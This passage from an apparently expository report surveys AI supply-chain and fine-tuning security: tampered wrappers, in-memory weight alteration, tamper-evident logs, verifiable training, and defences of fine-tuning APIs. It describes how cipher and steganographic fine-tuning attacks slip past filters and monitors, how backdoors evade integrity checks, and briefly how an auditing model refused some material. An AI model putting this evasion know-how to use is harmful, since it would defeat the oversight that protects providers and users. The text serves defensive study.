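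Changes confined to one file were easy to detect. When the researchers split a change between the wrapper and the configuration file, each file looked harmless by itself, and a scanner that examined them separately had much less to find. A signed manifest helps here because the serving machine doesn't need to analyze what the files do. It compares their hashes with the approved ones, and the hashes of altered files won't match.

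In this laboratory demonstration, the change acted only on the answer after the model had finished writing it, and it reached only developers who had downloaded and used the altered files. Users may not notice the difference, though, because if a wrapper rewrites a good answer, they see only the rewritten version.

How much a signature would help depends on who publishes the altered files. Arif and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a genuine model, adds a wrapper and uploads the bundle as if it were the official release. A developer who checks for the original publisher's signature on the whole bundle would notice the change. But if the publisher itself is dishonest, the altered bundle would carry a valid signature. The researchers therefore also propose a program that verifies the wrapper while the service is running and records how it behaves. They argue that developers should treat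 templates and configuration files as part of the release and protect them as carefully as the weights, rather than let anyone edit them.

Stored models on a developer's own computer also need protection. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a serious flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running models locally, and lastingly poison a model's behaviour. NVIDIA patched the flaw in August 2026. If such an attack changes files on the disk, a manifest check would stop the changed files from loading at the next start, as long as the intruder can't also replace the public key that the computer uses for the check.

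### A model altered in memory

All these checks apply to files. The model that answers users is a copy in the serving machine's memory, and the copy can change after the file has passed every check.

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration of this on an NVIDIA computing platform. Garland (2026) describes it as a joint effort with NVIDIA in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the researchers remotely changed the weights that a model was using, and the model then gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another scenario, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user had no sign of it.

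For tuning, this means someone can change a model's behaviour without a training run, a prompt edit or any new file. The firm also warns in its report that a small change during operation could make a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe software library or write a particular security flaw (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

The attacker generally needs a position on a network that reaches the auxiliary processors that help run or manage the server, and the operator must have switched off certain protections. NVIDIA told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium has an interest in the subject because it sells security products for this kind of hardware, but two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible.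 One called the attacks fundamentally the same as other known attacks on memory. NVIDIA's reply doesn't dispute the result. It mostly raises the question of how many operators have the protections switched on, and the demonstration provides no evidence about that.

Earlier work on memory errors damaged models more crudely. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* summarises research in which deliberately induced errors in an NVIDIA graphics processor's memory could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%. Any operator who monitors the model's performance would notice that drop, but a few answers changed in a chosen direction are much harder to notice if the model otherwise behaves as before.

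The prompt has a similar weakness. When thousands of conversations begin with the same system prompt, the serving software can process the prompt once and store the intermediate results in memory, in a KV cache that all of them share. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) studied what happens when a single bit of these results changes. Unlike corrupted weights, which affect every later answer, a corrupted cache block affects only the conversations that share it, so a test on another part of the service may miss the fault. The prompt file on the disk stays intact and its hash still matches. The researchers simulated the errors and could pick the exact bit to change, so the experiment shows how much damage such an error could do but gives little evidence of how easily an attacker could cause it. They also propose a defence that checks the integrity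 of the cache.

An operator can periodically rehash the weights in memory, but an attacker who can write to that memory may also be able to alter the checking program. The check is more reliable when it runs on separate, protected hardware. Restarting the machine loads a clean copy from the disk, but an attacker who still has access can repeat the change within a minute. Blocking access to the memory therefore makes sense as the main defence, with repeated hashing as a backup.

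### Logs that expose deletions

After a bad change reaches users, investigators rely on the log of who approved, signed and loaded what. Banerjee and Aarne include "tamper-proof logging" among the measures they want from AI developers. A person with full control of the computer can always delete the log, so a realistic aim is a tamper-evident log, which lets others detect the deletion.

In such a log, each entry includes the hash of the one before. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry number n is

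h(n) = H( entry n, h(n − 1) )

so it depends on the entry's own text and, through the previous hash, on everything earlier. Suppose an administrator at the shop evades the approval rule one evening:

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05 | Release manager signs release 41 |
| 2 | 23:10 | Administrator switches off the approval rule |
| 3 | 23:11 | Administrator merges a prompt edit without a reviewer |
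| 4 | 23:12 | Administrator switches the rule back on |

If she deletes only entry 3, anyone who checks the log finds that the hash in entry 4 doesn't match entry 2. If she rewords entry 3, the hash in entry 4 no longer matches it. But if she deletes entries 2 to 4, the remaining log is consistent. She can also delete entry 3 and recalculate the hash in entry 4. Even with a million later entries, a computer could recalculate all the hashes in seconds.

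The chain exposes these deletions only if somebody else has a copy of a later hash. The shop could send the newest hash to an outside company every hour. If it last sent one at 23:00, the administrator has until midnight to remove her three entries without contradicting any copy. Sending the hash after every entry would leave her almost no time.

| What someone does to the log | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does an outside copy of a later hash expose it? |
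|---|---|---|
| Deletes or edits one entry and leaves the others | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the newest entries | No | Yes |
| Deletes an entry and recalculates all later hashes | No | Yes |
| Shows different versions of the log to different people | No | Only if they compare their copies |
| Acts without creating an entry | No | No |

Reading a whole chain takes too long when it has a billion entries, so public logs such as Sigstore's combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left that depends on every entry. To prove that the log contains a particular signature, the operator needs to supply only one hash for each round of pairing. That is about 30 hashes for a billion entries, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

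Hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. A company can reduce this risk by programming its serving machines to refuse any release whose manifest is not in the log. A thief with the signing key then has to log his forged manifest before any machine will load the release, and the release manager can see in the log a release that she never signed.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular key or account signed exactly this file. If nobody has stolen the key, it also shows who approved the file, but it doesn't show that the file is safe.

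The instruction to shorten Claude Code's answers would have passed every check in this section, because Anthropic had approved it. The intruder's code in the Amazon Q extension could have passed too, since a build service that signs whatever it builds would have signed it.

Backdoors are the hardest case, because even an honest and careful signer may not know about them. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, unlike a change to program code that a security tool can flag. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor and that scanning a model's files won't reliably find a subtle one. Arif and colleagues are more optimistic and classify backdoors in weights as detectable offline. Experiments by Souly and colleagues support the more cautious view, since their poisoned models did about as well as before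 on ordinary tests.

A signature is more informative if the signer also signs a record of what she checked. She might attach a list of the tests, their results and the name of the person who ran them to the same hash. A customer can then see, for example, that the tests covered the refund policy but not backdoors.

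## Proving how a model was tuned

A supplier's signed record of how it trained a model can be false. Comparing hashes can't expose this, because training changes the weights and nobody knows in advance what they should become. Repeating the training and getting different weights doesn't prove the record false either, because two runs with the same data and settings can produce different weights.

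### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics processor splits each long sum among thousands of small tasks in a way that depends on the chip's design and on delays in its memory. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) compared three types of NVIDIA processor and found that training produced a different model on each, even with the same software, random seed and settings meant to make results repeatable. Such models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree on many individual questions.

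Developers can avoid the problem on a single type of hardware by fixing the order of the additions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built software with bit-for-bit repeatable results for both training and use, with little loss of speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) accordingly treats exact repetition of large models as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

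Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model trains on its own answers, which can depend on which other requests the server was handling at the time. According to *Detent* (2026), existing ways of removing this dependence make each piece of output text take 1.6 to 10.3 times as long to generate. Its alternative keeps most of the fast routines and holds constant only how the software chooses among them. With this method, reinforcement learning ran at nearly normal speed, but the results are repeatable only on the same installation and software version.

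### Recording a run and replaying it

To make a run replayable, the trainer has to save the starting weights, the data and their order, the code, the hyperparameters, the random seeds and the software versions. If the replay is exact, the only other thing the trainer has to save is a 32-byte hash of each checkpoint, because an auditor can regenerate the checkpoint and compare hashes. If the replay is only approximate, the hashes never match, so the trainer has to keep the checkpoints themselves.

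Hashes take up far less space than full checkpoints. The shop's 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB, and AdamW, a common training method, keeps two more numbers for every weight, so a full checkpoint is about 48 GB. A thousand checkpoints take up about 48 TB, while a thousand hashes take up 32 KB.

Srivastava and colleagues achieved exact replay across different processors. The trainer calculates with extra digits and regularly rounds them off, which removes most of the differences. Rounding fails when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

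Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 3.0001 and rounds down to 3, while the auditor gets 2.9999. If the auditor also rounds down, the result is 2. The trainer therefore doesn't record its decision when a value is very close to its rounded value, and the auditor rounds normally in those cases.

If the final weights still differ, the trainer and the auditor look for the first checkpoint where their results differ. They compare hashes of the middle checkpoint, then of the middle checkpoint in whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to see who is right. This procedure also protects an honest trainer against a careless or dishonest auditor.

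The method reproduced training exactly for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. An earlier method, which compares stored weights at every step, would have needed more than 140 times as much storage. But the shop's model is about 70 times larger than that GPT-2. Developers usually train large models with short, 16-bit numbers, and calculating with extra digits takes a lot of computation at that size. The auditor also has to repeat the whole run and needs access to the data and the starting weights. That is acceptable inside one company, but a provider such as OpenAI wouldn't give its weights to every customer who uploads data.

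### AFTUNE: replaying parts of a run in protected hardware

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check a provider's fine-tuning without seeing the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran. Running all the training there would be simpler but far too slow. For a small image model, it took 211 seconds instead of 7, and the language models tested did not fit into the 16 GB of protected memory.

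AFTUNE therefore divides a run into blocks. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, and each block covers a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps. For a model with 32 layers and a run of 128 steps, blocks of four layers and eight steps make 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. The check works as follows:

1. Before signing any contract, the provider publishes a hash of its base model. The customer hashes her own training data.
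2. During training, the provider saves the boundary states, which are the values that pass into and out of each block, along with the weights at its start and end. It sends their hashes to the customer.
3. When the training has finished, the customer chooses some blocks at random.
4. The protected hardware loads the saved states of those blocks, compares them with the hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the results agree apart from rounding. The customer learns only whether each block passed.

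The provider calculates the hashes itself, so it could hash false values. But each block's output is the next block's input, and the chain starts from the base model and the customer's data, so a false value contradicts the calculation in at least one block. The customer has to keep secret which blocks she will check until she has all the hashes. Otherwise, the provider could cheat in the blocks she won't check.

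For Llama-3.1-8B, AFTUNE increased the training time for 2,048 examples from 63 to 76 seconds (21%) and stored 146 GB of boundary states. With AdamW instead of the simpler default training method, training took 33% longer and the boundary states took up 207 GB. At that rate, a job with 100,000 examples would need about 10 TB. Checking one block in the default setting took 48 seconds, so checking every block in turn would take more than an hour and a half for a run that lasted 76 seconds. The customer can check blocks on several protected machines at once, but checking only a sample takes much less computation.

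### How many steps to check

Suppose someone altered a fraction f of a run's steps. A randomly chosen step is honest with probability 1 − f. If the customer checks k random steps, all of them are honest with probability (1 − f)^k, so she finds at least one altered step with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the steps are altered and a verifier checks 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one altered step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This holds for a run of any length, whether ten thousand steps or a million.

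But if someone altered only one step in a run of 100,000, 300 checks would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the customer would have to check 95,000 different steps to reach 95%. A planted backdoor falls between these two cases. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would fit in 16 batches of 16 examples. If each batch is one step, 300 checks have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 16.

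Jin and colleagues applied the same reasoning to Llama-3.1-8B, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the customer's examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the customer's examples | 10%, only where data enter the model | 97.8% |
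| Replaces all layers in a single step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Changes 10% of the weights in a single step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

These rates are calculated from the fewest blocks that each attack must touch, not measured in trials. The replaced examples affect only two of the blocks where data enter, so the formula gives 97.8% only if the customer checks about 85% of those blocks. The 10% must therefore be a share of all the blocks in the run. Choosing blocks by the kind of attack still helps a great deal, but for replaced data it means checking most of the blocks where data enter.

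AFTUNE works best against a provider that cheats to save money, because skipping a few steps saves almost nothing and skipping many is easy to detect. It works less well against a saboteur, who has no reason to alter more steps than necessary.

### Whether one altered step can matter

In an ordinary training step, the learning rate limits how far the weights can move, so a single bad batch usually does little. An intruder who controls the training machine can ignore that limit and record the weights of a different model, one with a backdoor, as the result of a single step. Honest training then continues from those weights, and every later step passes the check because the machine calculated it correctly. Further training may weaken the backdoor, but he can avoid most of that by making the swap near the end. The customer should therefore always check the last few steps as well as a random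 sample, though the intruder can respond by choosing an earlier step.

He might also try to hide small changes within the allowance for rounding. AFTUNE needs this allowance because training runs on graphics processors and the protected check on an ordinary processor. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or make the model get one chosen example wrong. Even these were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, so checking the right block should expose them.

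That result is reassuring about a change made all at once, but the experiments did not cover an attacker who adds a tiny change in every block, always in the same direction. If a harmful change is a thousand times larger than the allowance, a thousand additions, each as large as the allowance, could produce it, although normal training might undo some of them. Ordinary rounding errors mostly cancel out, so one possible defence is to look for differences that keep pointing the same way. Exact replay avoids the problem because it needs no allowance.

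AFTUNE can also check individual answers from the finished model, which matters because a provider could train faithfully and then serve a different model. The allowance for rounding differences weakens this check when it uses 16-bit numbers, because changes as small as those differences could still alter the model's output. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check answers.

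### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. The trainer first commits to its data and weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the trainer from changing them later. It then expresses each training step as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the trainer cheated, a test at one random point out of roughly 2^254 will almost certainly reveal it. The proof can cover every step, so it can catch even a single altered one, without protected hardware or a second training run.

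*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for adapters. Training only an adapter keeps the proof manageable. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a small adapter (rank 8) has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Before training, the trainer publishes three hashes, one each for the starting model, the dataset and the rules of the run. The dataset hash also covers the source, licence and preprocessing of each example. The rules include the learning rate, the training method and limits on certain kinds of data. The proof shows that every batch came from the hashed dataset, each update followed the stated method and the run stayed within its limits, such as no more than 5% medical examples. When the researchers deliberately changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

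They report that proving one step took 16.8 seconds with a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds with a rank-16 one. The final proof was 4.1 MB, and a laptop could check it in under 0.2 seconds. Such proofs work with whole numbers, so training has to use approximations, which made the model's perplexity about 2% worse.

The evaluation supports these claims only weakly. Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model, give its size or identify the proof software, so readers cannot tell what size of model the 16.8 seconds applies to. They also report combining the proofs of 10,000 steps for one pass through the data, but a pass through their larger dataset of 200,000 examples, in batches of 64, takes only 3,125 steps.

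A more fully documented system is much slower. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on six named models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For a single training example, the proof took 122 to 249 seconds and the commitments another 156 to 554 seconds on one high-end graphics processor. The commitments took up 136–233 MB, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. Akgül and colleagues' 16.8 seconds for a batch of 64 works out to about a quarter of a second per example. Their system may be faster partly because of better methods and more processors, but a much smaller model could explain the difference just as well.

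At the speed of Liao and colleagues' method, proving 2,048 examples for their smallest model would take more than six days. AFTUNE added 13 seconds for the same number of examples on a model more than twice as large, and checking each block took less than a minute. A full proof may be worth the time for a short, sensitive fine-tuning job, but of the two methods, only sampling is practical today for a long one.

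### A faithful run of a bad recipe

All three methods check a run against its recipe, but the recipe itself can be bad. If OpenAI had recorded its 2019 run, in which the reward sign was reversed, an auditor could have replayed it perfectly. If a customer unknowingly uploads poisoned examples, a provider that follows the recipe trains on them and passes every check. The starting model may already contain a backdoor.

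Descriptions of the data can be false too. A proof that at most 5% of the examples were medical relies on the labels in the committed dataset. If the trainer labelled medical records as general conversation, the calculation can be correct even though the dataset exceeds the limit. Somebody has to inspect the data before the trainer commits to them, because cryptography cannot replace that inspection.

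None of these systems has been demonstrated on reinforcement learning, where a checker would also have to confirm that the model wrote the recorded answers and that the approved reward code scored them. Repeatable generation of the kind described in *Detent* would make this easier, but the checker would still need a copy of every practice task and any outside tool the model used.

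## Customers who are allowed to tune the model

Proofs of correct training protect a customer from a dishonest provider. Providers also need protection from customers who want a model for a forbidden purpose. Such a customer has a valid login and permission to start a training job, so authentication and authorisation both succeed, but neither shows what the job is for.

A fine-tuning API lets a customer adapt a model that she can't download. She uploads a file of examples, each pairing a request with the answer she wants, and can usually choose some of the training settings. The provider screens the file, trains the model on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The customer can then send requests to her private model. An insurer, for example, might fine-tune a model to write letters in its house style.

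### Who can be harmed

Unlike an edit to a chatbot's system prompt, a customer's fine-tuning job normally changes only that customer's private model, as long as the provider keeps customers' models separate. Most of the people a malicious job could harm therefore never use the model. If the model no longer refuses harmful requests, the customer could use it to plan a fraud or a physical attack against them.

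The customer's own users are also at risk. If a company builds a tuned model into its product, those users are exposed to all the effects of the training, including unintended ones such as emergent misalignment.

A provider's checks can't prevent all of this, because a rejected attacker can still tune a model with public weights on his own computer, where nobody checks the data. The checks matter most for dangerous abilities that only closed models have.

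### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its published schedule. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it shut out those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires the model they are based on. For GPT-4.1 and its mini version that will be 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes either one in the first days of January can use the result for less than two weeks.

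These conditions depend on past use, so they don't amount to vetting. In its schedule, OpenAI also gives no reason for the closure, so the closure is poor evidence that the company considered fine-tuning too dangerous.

Google still offers the service for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how a customer can start a job from a web console or a program and add an automatic evaluation afterwards. Because the customer decides whether to run this evaluation, it can't protect others from that customer. Access to newer versions may be narrower. In *Allowlist request*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a customer reported that only Gemini 2.5 models appeared as tunable and asked Google to approve its project for a 3.1 model. Customers can fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, according to the software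 company Tessl, which wrote about the market after OpenAI's announcement.

### Safety without losing the customers

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) states the provider's problem formally. A customer uploads a dataset D of requests and answers and may set hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The provider trains its model M on D and serves the result, M_D. An attacker looks for a D that makes M_D give harmful answers. The provider looks for a defence that detects as many harmful datasets or requests as possible while keeping false alarms below some limit, so that the service stays useful to honest customers. Without that limit, the provider could solve the problem by rejecting every job.

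The provider can screen the dataset before training, change the training itself (for example by mixing in examples of safe behaviour), or monitor requests to the finished model. The monitor can be a separate model that the attacker hasn't trained. The tuned model can also judge its own input, and it can interpret whatever the customer taught it, but the customer may have trained it to mislead the monitor.

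Youstra and colleagues focused on cipher attacks, in which a customer teaches the model a code so that harmful requests and answers look harmless or meaningless. Their benchmark, CIFR, includes seven successful attacks with different codes. It also includes legitimate fine-tuning jobs for general conversation, protein science and learning from a stronger model's answers, because a defence must let these through. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on all the jobs. They left some codes out of the defence's training data to test it on codes it had never seen.

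### Monitoring the model's activations

Their own defence monitors activations, the numbers that a model calculates internally as it processes text. For each request, it takes the activations at the last token in one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results. It then converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful. This kind of monitor is called a linear probe. It adds little computation because the model calculates the activations anyway. The provider chooses the probability at which it blocks a request, and can send borderline cases to a person.

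The researchers trained the probe on activations from several tuned models at once and compared it with three other monitors. The table gives the share of harmful coded requests that each monitor caught.

| Monitor | Four codes in the probe's training data | Two new codes similar to those | One code of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% | 0% |
| A separate Claude model, told to watch for codes | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% | 100% |
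| The tuned model judging its own input | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% | 99.7% |
| Probe | 100% | 96.8–99.3% | 99.5% |

Youstra and colleagues summarise the probe's accuracy as over 99%, which is true for every code except one. On that code the probe scored 96.8%, and both prompted language models did better. The probe's main advantage is that it never failed badly, whereas the separate model missed more than half of the requests in one code.

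A weakness in the benchmark makes all the monitors look better than they are. The researchers tested the models that had learned codes only on harmful requests, so a monitor that raised an alarm at anything in code would have scored 100%. Such a monitor could still be useful, since few honest customers need a secret code, but recognising a code is easier than recognising harm. On the honest models the probe was at least 99.6% accurate. That figure covers both harmful and ordinary requests, so it does not imply a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The researchers describe the false-alarm rates only as "low to moderate".

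They also didn't test the probe against attackers who know about it and try to evade it. They found more than 100 independent patterns in the activations that could each identify harmful requests, and warn that any single probe may miss harm that shows up in the others. The attack may also improve. Larger models lost less of their ability when working in code, and although the test model failed to learn two more secure codes, the researchers expect future models to manage harder ones.

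### Why checking one example at a time isn't enough

OpenAI's filter missed nearly all the coded requests because it couldn't read them. A better filter might learn to, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no filter will be sufficient if it judges each training example or each later exchange separately. Their attack uses ordinary variation in harmless answers to pass forbidden information to the customer. The argument has four premises:

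1. Providers allow some requests that contain harmful text, as long as the request itself is harmless.
2. A model's normal answers to such requests vary in ways that nobody would find suspicious.
3. Fine-tuning can make this variation carry information to someone who knows how to interpret it.
4. A filter that judges exchanges separately has to accept those that are harmless and typical of the original model.

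If all four are true, every training example and every later exchange can pass the filter even though the model is producing output the provider has forbidden.

The premise about harmful text would no longer hold if a provider banned all requests involving such text. But a forum moderator may need a model to classify a threat, and a court may need a model to translate one. The ban would also have to cover use of the finished model, because the attack still worked, though usually less well, when the training data contained no harmful text.

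Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the premise about variation is hard to dispute. Having a second model reword every answer would disrupt signals in the wording but not those in the content, and it would also spoil the style that honest customers paid for.

Davies and colleagues have experimental evidence for the premise about fine-tuning. They tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service, whose screening accepted the data, and tested the tuned model on new multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. The two versions of the attack produced 98 to 100% correct answers. The researchers then added their own monitors for rule-breaking and suspicious exchanges. With both monitors in place, the attack still scored 82 to 100%, while the scores of two older cipher attacks fell to between 16 and 34%.

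The premise about what a filter must accept is a judgement about how many honest customers' exchanges a provider should be willing to block. A provider can always make a filter stricter, but if an attacker's exchanges really are typical of the original model, the stricter filter will block honest ones at a similar rate.

The argument makes a convincing case that filters that read text have limits, but it doesn't show that the attack is practical. The test sets had only 61 and 39 questions. Choosing one of four answers conveys just two bits, so a long set of instructions would take many exchanges. The researchers proposed a way to get longer answers but didn't test it. They also had similar questions with known answers to train on, and they don't think this is the most practical attack.

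It is also unclear whether the argument applies to the activation probe, which checks one request at a time but uses the model's internal calculations. Davies and colleagues suspect that their tuned models compute the harmful answer as usual and only change how they express it. If so, a probe might detect the answer before the model disguises it. Youstra and colleagues mention this attack but leave testing it to future work.

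Davies and colleagues leave open whether broader checks would work. A check of the whole dataset could look for a link between some harmless feature of the answers and the content of the questions that no single question-answer pair would reveal. A check of the account could add up small warning signs from several jobs and from later use, and a check of the finished model could compare its behaviour with the original's. In a small experiment, they spread the hidden signal over more variations, which should make it harder to find in a dataset, but they did not test this against a dataset-wide detector.

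### An AI agent that audits each job

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined a check of the dataset with a check of the model. Their auditor is an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates a finished job before the customer gets access to it and scores its risk from 0 to 10. They chose Sonnet over the more capable Opus 4 because Opus's own safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the dangerous material. The agent can use these tools in any order:

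- view individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset, so that a few bad examples don't escape notice
- send the same request to the original and the tuned model and compare the answers
- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- adapt that test to a suspected attack, for example by translating the requests into a code
- write and run short programs

The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious jobs and five honest ones. The malicious jobs included cipher attacks, a backdoor, a dataset with only 1% harmful examples, and subliminal learning from lists of numbers that a misaligned model had written. Ordinary content filters missed all eight. With each set of tools, the agent audited every job 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of honest ones.

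| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training examples only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training examples, both models and the adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |

With all its tools, the agent detected each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. In one audit it worked out a code from three training examples, asked the tuned model a harmful question in that code and deciphered the answer. The standard test did badly because it didn't include the codes and triggers that many of the attacks needed. Subliminal learning was the hardest to detect because the dataset contained no sign of the attack. None of the eight attacks was the kind Davies and colleagues describe.

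The 1% false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from one alarm in 100 audits, and those audits covered only five jobs. Even if they had covered 100 different jobs, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The single alarm also explains the 6.2% in the table, because that audit gave an honest job a very high score, and few audits of malicious jobs scored higher.

A single agent using only the training examples and the two models detected 5.6% of the attacks without a false alarm. When a second agent reviewed ten such audits of the same job before giving a final score, detection rose to 49.4%, but each job took more than ten times as much computation.

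Some of the high scores for honest jobs had a real basis. A model tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. A strong auditor can also talk an ordinary model into misbehaving and then blame the customer's training. An attacker could also try to manipulate the auditor, since it reads data the attacker wrote. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the auditor this way, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

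### Defences during training

A provider could also try to make the training itself preserve safe behaviour, so that the provider wouldn't have to recognise malicious customers. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested published defences of this kind on the same set of small models, mostly with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

In one experiment, training on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, which a data filter has no reason to reject, was enough to weaken the refusals of two models. One went from refusing 74% of harmful requests to 6%, and the other from 100% to 22%. The researchers trained the models themselves and controlled all the settings, which a customer of a commercial service may not be able to do.

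The defences helped only a little, or only in some conditions. Lisa, which alternates between training on the customer's task and training on safe behaviour, reduced harmful outputs by 5.5 to 12.5 percentage points, for example from 89% to 78.5%. Li and colleagues report that it barely affected accuracy on the customer's task, but that accuracy was about 53% with or without Lisa, on a task with two possible answers. The models had learned almost nothing about the task, so there was little accuracy for a defence to reduce.

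SaLoRA, which keeps updates away from the parts of a model most important for safety, worked well on harmless data. One model trained with it refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% after ordinary training. But when 5% of the data was openly harmful, the two tested models complied with 84% and 88% of harmful requests, compared with 96% and 94% without the defence. SaLoRA therefore looks more useful for preventing accidents by honest customers than for stopping attackers. Obliviate, which is meant to remove backdoors, reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 4% but left another's at 100%.

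*A Few Steps Further* (2026) found a similar problem with defences that developers build into a model before releasing its weights. It tested six of them on four models, and harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs as the harmful training continued. An attacker who has the weights can keep training, whereas a provider that runs the training itself can refuse to continue, which is an advantage of a fine-tuning API over publishing the weights. Li and colleagues' harmless examples relied on training the model far too long on very little data, which a provider can also limit.

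### When most alarms are false

Few customers of a fine-tuning service are likely to be malicious, so most of the customers flagged by even an excellent detector will be honest. Suppose one job in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector flags 99% of malicious jobs and 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 99 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged jobs, or about 9%, would be malicious.

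In general, if m is the share of malicious jobs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

d · m / (d · m + f · (1 − m))

Nobody has published a reliable figure for m, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Malicious jobs | True alarms, if the detector catches 99% | True alarms, if it catches 56.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 5% |
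| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% |

Both columns assume a 1% false-alarm rate, and 56.2% is the auditing agent's detection rate. Reducing false alarms would change the result much more than improving detection. With 99% detection and one malicious job in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true.

A provider therefore shouldn't ban a customer because of one alarm. It can hold the job, run a second check and ask the customer what the model is for. Spending an hour on each of the 1,098 alarms would take one person about 27 weeks of full-time work, which a large provider can afford. A second automatic check would reduce this work only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both checks flag Kashmiri as suspicious, the second won't clear the customer who speaks it.

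Monitors that check every request also raise many false alarms for customers who send a lot of requests. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, an honest customer who sends 10,000 a day will cause ten false alarms a day. The provider has to look at the pattern across the customer's account instead of at single alarms, for example by checking whether alarms are much more frequent than for similar customers.

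### Vetting, tiers and tests

Vetting customers makes detection more effective because it limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose a detector catches a certain malicious job 56.2% of the time, and the attacker can open a new account after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has an 82% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. Verifying a company's identity and payment details before granting access makes each new account slow and expensive to get.

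Vetting customers makes a larger share of alarms false. If it keeps out nine of every ten malicious customers, the share of malicious jobs falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A tenth as many attacks get through, but now only about 1% of alarms are real, so reviewers may stop taking them seriously. Vetting also can't detect a dishonest employee at a respectable company or a thief who has stolen the company's password. Small companies and independent researchers would find it hardest to pass because they have less paperwork to show.

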